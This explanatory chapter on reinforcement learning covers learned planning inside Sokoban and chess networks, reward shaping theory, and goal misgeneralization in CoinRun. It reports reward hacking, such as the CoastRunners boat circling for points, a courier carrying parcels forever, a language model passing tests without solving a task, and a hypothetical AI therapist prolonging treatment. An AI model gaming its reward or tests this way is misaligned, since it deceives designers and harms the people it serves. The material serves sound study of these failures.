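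Treating outcomes as equivalent can cause problems if the designer leaves something important out of the target. Suppose a glass stands between the box and its target. If the target specifies only the box's position, an attempt that smashes the glass counts as just as successful as one that goes around it. Relabelling makes this worse, because even an attempt that breaks the glass and misses the target becomes a successful example of how to move the box to where it ended up.

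The measure of success can also be too loose. The box in the pushing task was 5 cm wide and the tolerance was 7 cm, so the box could count as delivered without touching the target point. A humanoid that throws itself at the target gets credit for every step it spends nearby, whether or not it is standing. If the designer wanted it to walk around the maze wall, the measure would be wrong to count vaulting over the wall as a success.

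A precise measure doesn't help if the target is wrong. Suppose an operator wants the arm to put a box on a trolley and enters the trolley's current position. If someone then moves the trolley, a well-trained arm will still carry the box to the entered coordinates and drop it on the floor.

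## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan from reward

The robot-arm experiments measured whether the box arrived, which doesn't show whether the network had planned a route beforehand. Researchers have found such plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, even though the designers had built in no planner and trained the networks only on reward.

### Pushing boxes for points

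A Sokoban player walks around a grid with walls and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a reward scheme from earlier work:

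| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| every step | −0.01 |
| a box moves onto a target | +1 |
| a box moves off a target | −1 |
| all four boxes are on targets | +10 |

Before discounting, a direct solution in 40 steps earns 4 + 10 − 0.4 = 13.6. The penalty for pushing a box off a target cancels the bonus for pushing it on, so the agent can't collect points by moving one box back and forth. An episode lasts at most 120 steps.

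An action that earns an immediate reward can lower the agent's total reward. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns 1 straight away, but if the box then blocks a corridor the agent still needs, the agent misses the 10 for finishing.

### A network with time to think

Guez and his colleagues at DeepMind used an actor–critic method to train a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The network receives a picture of the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate model of the game and no built-in search.

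The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Any one of those numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. To update a square, a layer applies kernels, which are 3 by 3 grids of weights, to the values on that square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same kernels for every square. The network also sends a summary of the whole board to every square, so some information can travel faster than it would from neighbour to neighbour.

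Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass through the three layers is called a "tick". The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation on the next move.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. In the same tests, an agent that simulated moves with a learned model solved 84%. The DRC also performed well on levels with seven boxes, after training only on levels with four. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, didn't benefit from waiting.

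Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by its effects. They reasoned that a planner should handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans if it internally forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require an explicit model. The researchers trained a DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

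They guessed that a planner would store two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill in the correct answers only after an episode had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the answers from the network's memory. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square, the probe gives each possible answer $k$ (up, down, left, right or never) a score of

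$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and predicts the answer with the highest score. The weights $w_k$ are the only thing the probe learns. It has 160 of them, too few to solve a puzzle by itself, so a good prediction suggests that the network has already done the work.

The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Adding the memory for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its prediction about a square in its memory for that square. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

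The plan is a map of routes, which doesn't fully specify the order of the moves. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input.

The researchers watched how the arrows changed, because the arrows alone don't show that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, it switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the researchers added a wall partway through the episode, and the network planned a way around it without any change to its weights.

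Because these examples were selected, evaluation is the least well supported part of the case for planning. The evidence that the plans improve with time is broader. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows tended to match the agent's later actions more closely with each tick.

They also examined checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a checkpoint's plan, the more extra levels it solved when given time to wait. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of waiting appeared within 70 million steps in another DRC. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

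### Making the agent take the long way round

A probe can detect information that a network never uses. To find out whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it. They could strengthen a particular arrow by adding the probe's weights for that direction to the network's memory of the square:

$$g' = g + w_k, \quad \text{so} \quad w_k \cdot g' = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

The score for direction $k$ goes up by the squared length of $w_k$.

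The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. Without edits, the agent took the short path. The researchers then marked squares on the short path as "never" and added one arrow at the start of the long path, so the network had to work out the rest of the long path itself. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they also made edits of similar size with random weights.

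| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edits | Box's path | Box's path, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rate of random edits varied widely between sets of random weights, so the smallest gap, for box paths in layer 1, is weak evidence by itself. The results for layer 3 are much clearer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also shifted to the long path after the edit, which suggests that the agent changed course because its plan had changed.

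### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC constructs its plans. They studied a network with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step instead of 0.01.

Individual channels store the network's plan, so the researchers could read it without probes. A box-right channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the network plans to push a box to the right. The researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which represent the future movements of boxes or the agent. The other 37 include channels for the next action and for the positions of targets, as well as 21 that they couldn't interpret.

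A plan starts at both ends. When the network sees the board, it activates path channels near the boxes and near the targets. Other kernels then extend these fragments, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and its target is on square 7. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. In an idealized version of the process, the box-right channel fills up like this:

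| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | → | | | | | → |
| 1 | → | → | | | → | → |
| 2 | → | → | → | → | → | → |

The two fragments meet after two rounds. Extending the route only from the box would take five.

In the corridor, Q-learning moved value back from the reward by one square per episode. The DRC does something similar within a single episode, using activity in its memory instead of changes to its weights. Its kernels also encode that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. So the network learned part of a model of the game, although its designers trained it without one.

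Routes also have to turn corners and avoid walls. Separate kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. At walls, the network produces negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route, which weakens it and allows an alternative to replace it.

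Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a board of 20 by 20 squares. A route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction until the other branch became stronger, and that branch connected with the route from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

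The researchers repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. Negative values in the channels for imminent moves also have other functions, such as settling conflicts between directions.

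If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other, and usually only the stronger one is still active after a step or two. When the researchers removed the kernels that cause this competition between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. But sometimes one box has to go right from a square and another box later has to go down from it. The network then keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel until the earlier push is over.

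To carry out the plan, the network needs a route for the agent as well as the boxes. It copies each box's route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the move for the agent's current square. By changing the last of these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different action in 99.7% of cases. Changing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases.

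The researchers also tested whether the path channels preserve the plan between moves. They erased what these channels had stored and let the network recompute it from a single observation. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. To check whether the difference arose only because there are more path channels, they repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

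The researchers used this understanding to improve the network without retraining it. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers strengthened the kernels that maintain and extend the routes, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. A small probe chose the moves because the original output layer fits only one board size. The strengthening factor is given as 1.4 in the main text, but according to the more detailed appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop.

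### Which route the network prefers

The penalty for each step favours short solutions, and the network usually finds them. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the path channels doesn't reflect the length of a route. The network chooses short routes because they are usually the first to connect a box with a target.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its memory. One would be 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, but each lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, whose activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, the network chose the shorter one.

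Training on the reward therefore gave the network a criterion that differs from the one in the reward function. The two mostly agree in ordinary play, and it took an artificial starting state to reveal the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They regard the difference as harmless in this case.

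The network can also give up some reward to gain time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe an earlier finding that it often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. Each step of waiting reduces its reward by 0.1, a small loss if waiting prevents a push that would forfeit the reward of 10 for finishing.

Even so, the network's plans are flexible only in how they reach the goal. The targets' positions are part of the input, so the network can find routes to targets anywhere on the board, much as the robot arm can move a box to any coordinates. But it has no input for what a box on a target is worth. If the designer now wanted boxes kept off the targets, a trained DRC would keep planning routes to the targets until the designer retrained it or edited its plans.

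### Beyond one kind of network

These experiments show that training with a single reward number per step can be enough to produce plans that cause an agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and signs of competition between directions in most. In the main network, this competition developed after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training.

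However, the DRC's design makes this kind of planning easy to learn. Its memory has a place for every square, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other networks may learn different algorithms, in Sokoban or elsewhere.

Bush and colleagues began to test this. A DRC with nine layers and only one tick per move also represented plans, so the repeated ticks aren't essential. They also found plans in a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory of earlier moves. Its predictions about boxes improved over roughly the first ten blocks, and its predictions about the agent's own path improved until about the sixteenth. It seemed to refine its plan from block to block, as the DRC does from tick to tick. But the ResNet still processed the board square by square.

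The evidence was weaker for a DRC that played Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probes that worked in Sokoban found little. Probes that predicted the agent's path over only the next 16 steps did better, and the network often seemed to plan as far as a particular pill or an edible ghost. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

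Even the Sokoban network isn't fully understood. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network interrupts work on one box to push another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the route it chooses.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a related ability in a network with a very different design. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text. It chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

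To find positions that require looking ahead, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each has one winning line of play, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move and sometimes further moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the player's next move before choosing the current one.

To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, in a way that changed the stronger network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker one's. They then ran the original position through the network while replacing its activity on one square, in one layer, with activity from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square where the player's next move would end reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50%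 to 13%. Apart from the destination of the current move and the square that differed between the positions, the most influential other square produced an average reduction of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the current decision. One component often carries it from the destination of the later move to the destination of the earlier one. Zeroing a single number in this component, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, sharply reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the destination of the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

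The result extends the evidence for learned look-ahead to a larger network, with 109 million weights, that was not built for planning research. It is weaker evidence about reward, because Leela's developers trained this version to imitate the results of an earlier model's searches, so it could have learned to look ahead by copying a program that did. The selection of puzzles also favoured look-ahead, and the tests followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives.

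Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the same network's learned priors, its expectations about which moves are likely to be good, can override the results of its look-ahead.

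## How a racing boat learned to circle for points

The Sokoban reward includes a penalty that stops the agent from collecting points by moving one box back and forth. The boat-racing game CoastRunners has no such safeguard, and its score became the best-known example of a reward function that doesn't match what its designers wanted.

### Three targets in a lagoon

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they used it as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

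Instead of finishing the race, the trained agent drove in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets and timing its circles to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

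The learning algorithm found a policy that earned a very high reward. The failure lay in the reward function, which makes this a clear case of reward hacking. The result doesn't settle what goal the agent learned. It may have learned to steer towards targets wherever they were, or only to circle in that lagoon. Removing the lagoon's targets would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

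Some invented numbers show why circling can beat finishing. Suppose each target earns 1, crossing the finishing line earns 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. A boat that hits a target now and another every 5 steps forever has a return of

$$1 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^5} \approx 20.4.$$

A boat one step from the finishing line can earn only 10 by crossing it. It would earn more by turning round if it could reach its first target in the lagoon within 70 steps.

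If the finish line is 100 steps from the lagoon and there are no targets in between, a larger reward for finishing would make leaving the lagoon the better choice only if it exceeded 55. This threshold also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, circling is worth about 200, so an agent that gives more weight to the distant future has a stronger reason to keep circling.

### Why designers reward progress

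Designers could avoid the loop by rewarding only the finish, but such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. So they often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, although the points were already part of the game.

Extra rewards can help even when the designer can measure the goal exactly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this with a simulated agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness, which represented the designer's goal, rose by 1 for every step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty.

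The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on a Q-learning agent. The best of them gave these rewards:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore got 0.04 more reward per step when it wasn't also thirsty. This gave it a reason to drink before it had learned that drinking would let it eat. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst.

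Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than none. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life but lowered its fitness, because they made avoiding thirst too rewarding. So the same kind of bonus that helps an agent learn can also distract it from the goal.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, its designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. An agent with unlimited experience could learn from the hunger reward alone that water is useful, but a real agent has limited time, so its designer has to decide how much help to build into the reward.

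### A bonus that cancels around every loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the potential-based bonuses mentioned earlier don't change which policy is best. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, perhaps a rough measure of progress, the extra reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over $L$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

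$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \cdots = \gamma^L\Phi(s_L) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All the potentials in between cancel. If the agent goes round a loop and returns to the state $s$ where it started, the sum is

$$-(1-\gamma^L)\,\Phi(s).$$

This is never positive if the potential is zero or more, so the extra rewards can't make circling worthwhile. The table shows a boat going around a five-step loop, with γ = 0.99.

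| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | −2.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1.04 |

The boat gains on the first three steps and loses slightly more on the way back. Its discounted total is −0.196, which matches the formula −(1 − 0.99⁵) × 4.

If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^L\Phi(s_L)$ shrinks to zero. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Every policy's value from the starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds for negative potentials, where a loop brings a small gain but every other course of action gains just as much in the long run.

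The guarantee holds only if the designer uses the same discount factor as the agent and the potential depends only on the state. In a task that ends, every final state also needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the term for the last state remains, and the agent may prefer one ending to another because of the final state's potential. For example, if a wreck ends the episode and the wrecked boat's state has a high potential, the boat may get more reward by crashing.

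CoastRunners could have used this kind of reward, with the number of fallen targets as the potential. The boat would gain reward when it knocked a target over and lose reward when the target reappeared. The Sokoban reward has nearly this form, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential and no discounting.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any bonus of a different form can change the best policy in some environment. So a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to be sure that it is safe. The theorem guarantees only that a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy under the original reward. Such a bonus can't correct a mistake in that reward, and it may not speed up learning, since a badly chosen potential can lead the agent into dead ends.

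### When a means becomes an end

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites this case along with the boat. In both, the designers rewarded a means as if it were an end. The paper shows that in some environments, even a slight error of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour.

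Their example has three states, which we can picture as those of a courier. Waiting for a parcel earns 0, carrying one earns −1, and delivering it earns $M$, a large number. A waiting courier that looks for work finds a parcel with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Once it has a parcel, it can deliver it on the next step or keep carrying it. After a delivery, it must go back to waiting. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

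Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 waiting, one carrying and one delivering. It earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to pick up a parcel and carry it forever, which earns −1 per step.

If the designer mistakenly sets the reward for carrying at 2 instead of −1, a full round earns 102, or 1 per step, while carrying a parcel forever earns 2 per step. An agent that maximizes the written reward will therefore never deliver anything. A delivery earns fifty times as much as a step of carrying, but deliveries are too rare to make up the difference.

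Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of error by how far the written reward $\hat r$ mixes the intended reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ of each state under the best policy:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*.$$

The definition also allows for shifting or rescaling $\hat r$, which doesn't change the best policy. Value here means the total future reward above the long-run average. The table shows a mixture with β = 0.03, with the value of waiting set to zero.

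| State | Intended reward | Value | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| carrying | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| delivering | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Carrying has almost as much value as delivering because a delivery is only one step away. A mixture with 3% value is therefore enough to make carrying forever the best policy.

Marklund and colleagues prove that no share of value is small enough to be safe in general. For any β above zero, the worst policy becomes the best one under the written reward if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. Their proof uses $\varepsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, though the courier shows that smaller values of $M$ can be enough. Two properties of the environment cause the trouble:

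- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in many environments with these properties, but they leave a general proof for later work.

The example also shows why potential-based shaping is safer. If the designer used value as a potential instead of including it directly in the reward, the courier would receive the increase in value once, when it picked up the parcel, rather than being rewarded again at every step while holding it.

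### How human feedback mixes reward with value

Designers often learn a reward function from human choices because one is hard to write by hand. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The learning algorithm models the probability of choosing one clip over the other as depending on the difference in their total rewards, and finds the rewards that best explain the choices.

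But people also consider what is likely to happen next. A person who wants parcels delivered will probably prefer a clip of the courier picking one up over a clip of it still waiting, even though carrying a parcel reduces the reward. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as judging each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends.

Suppose both clips start in the same state $s_0$ and last one step, ending in $s_1$ and $s_1'$. The reward for the starting state cancels:

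$$[\,r(s_0) + V_*(s_1)\,] - [\,r(s_0) + V_*(s_1')\,] = V_*(s_1) - V_*(s_1').$$

The person's choices therefore depend only on value, but the algorithm has no term for value, so it fits them using reward alone. Given unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the reward function it learns is exactly the value function plus a constant. This is the most extreme mixture, with β = 1. In the courier example, this learned reward makes carrying forever the best policy whenever a delivery earns more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

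In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, which suggests that the reward function had come to include the value of getting closer to the key. This evidence comes from only one game, and Marklund and colleagues concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their formula exactly.

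In theory, the advantage of an action is another learned quantity that is safe to use as a reward. It is the action's value minus the value of the state, $q_*(s,a) - v_*(s)$. Using the exact advantage preserves the best policies, because it equals what potential-based shaping gives on average when the optimal value is the potential. However, Marklund and colleagues report that agents did poorly in several environments when Knox and colleagues tested rewards that only approximated the advantage.

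### A formal definition of reward hacking

The boat and the courier raise the question of how closely a written reward has to match the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

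Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's values under the two reward functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, so raising a policy's value under the written reward can never lower its value under the intended one.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the written reward and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

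Suppose the written reward gives 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. The written reward and the owner's true reward are then an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because cleaning one more rewarded room is always worth at least as much to the owner as cleaning the kitchen.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 0.5, then raises the probability to 0.6 for the attic and lowers it to 0.3 for the kitchen. Its expected written reward rises from 1 to 1.1, but the expected number of clean rooms falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

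Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Across all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If the two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change to a policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets still allow small changes.

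Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that excludes some degenerate cases. The same paper extends the impossibility result to planners. Even if the reward is correct, when an agent's model of its environment is wrong in a way that changes how it ranks policies, some policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real environment.

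These theorems show that hacking is possible, not that it is likely. The definition counts any reversal, even a tiny one or one that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but nobody expects the robot to discover that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for an unhackable reward "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a good definition should separate reasonable approximations from unrelated reward functions and specify how bad the outcome has to be to count as hacking.

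In a 2022 study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings. Training led to reward hacking in five of them.

### Revising the reward after watching the agent

A designer who sees a boat going in circles can change the reward and train it again. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that, up to 2022, designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. They also suggested training agents to imitate human players, or using many similar games to infer that finishing usually matters in a race.

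Revising the reward works well if someone can recognize the failure before it does any harm and retraining is practical. CoastRunners met these conditions, since the boat was in a game and anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. But the designers had to look at something other than the reward, because the score alone would have suggested that the agent raced better than people.

The change also has to remove the cause. Suppose the designers delete the lagoon's targets, but the boat can find another loop with a target every 8 steps. Under the invented rewards above, that loop is worth about 12.9, still more than the 10 for finishing. Rewarding the boat only once for each target would remove every such loop.

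One check early in training isn't enough. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the intended and written rewards rose together at first, but with further training the intended reward suddenly collapsed while the written one kept rising. They recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

Validation is harder when failure looks like success, as it also does when a language model's answer passes a test without solving the task. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapy transcripts might favour these short exercises, and a cured patient would stop coming, which would end the reward. The AI might therefore repeat the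 one-minute exercise indefinitely. Each session would look like ordinary therapy, so the provider would discover the problem only by tracking whether patients recovered.

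## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

The racing boat earned a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. An agent can also fail to earn a correctly defined reward because it has learned to pursue something else. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game built to test how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on.

The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to run and jump past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else. This reward function is exactly right if the designer wants the agent to get the coin.

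Langosco and colleagues used an actor–critic method to train agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. In every level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger percentages reduced the failures further.

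### Collecting coins by accident

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins even if it ignores them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them.

For comparison, a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The baseline ignored what was on the screen, so its successes were all accidental, and the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Even that difference needn't mean that the coin attracted the agent, because an agent that avoids monsters and lava gets further and so runs into more coins. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in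 plain view behind it.

A better control keeps the agent's skill the same and hides the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind did this in a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

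The DeepMind replication used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, so the failure doesn't depend on one particular method. Mild variety in training was enough to prevent the failure: agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It requires an agent that could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* counts an agent as capable of this if a little further tuning would make it achieve the goal. The agent's behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with another, so that we can view it as performing some other task well. The CoinRun agent fits this definition because it can run and jump well enough to reach most coins but uses these skills to get to the end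 of the level.

Another agent shows why it matters whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. It earned a reward for each coloured sphere it visited in the correct order and a penalty for each wrong visit. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, but it didn't use them to correct its behaviour.

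### Why the reward couldn't decide between the goals

Suppose one reward function for CoinRun gives 10 for touching the coin, and another gives 10 for reaching the spot next to the end wall. The coin is on that spot in every training level, so the two functions give the same reward at every step.

The learning algorithm works only with observations, actions and rewards. If we trained the agent twice from the same random seed, once with each reward function, every update would be identical and both runs would produce the same network. The result doesn't depend on which of the two goals the designer had in mind.

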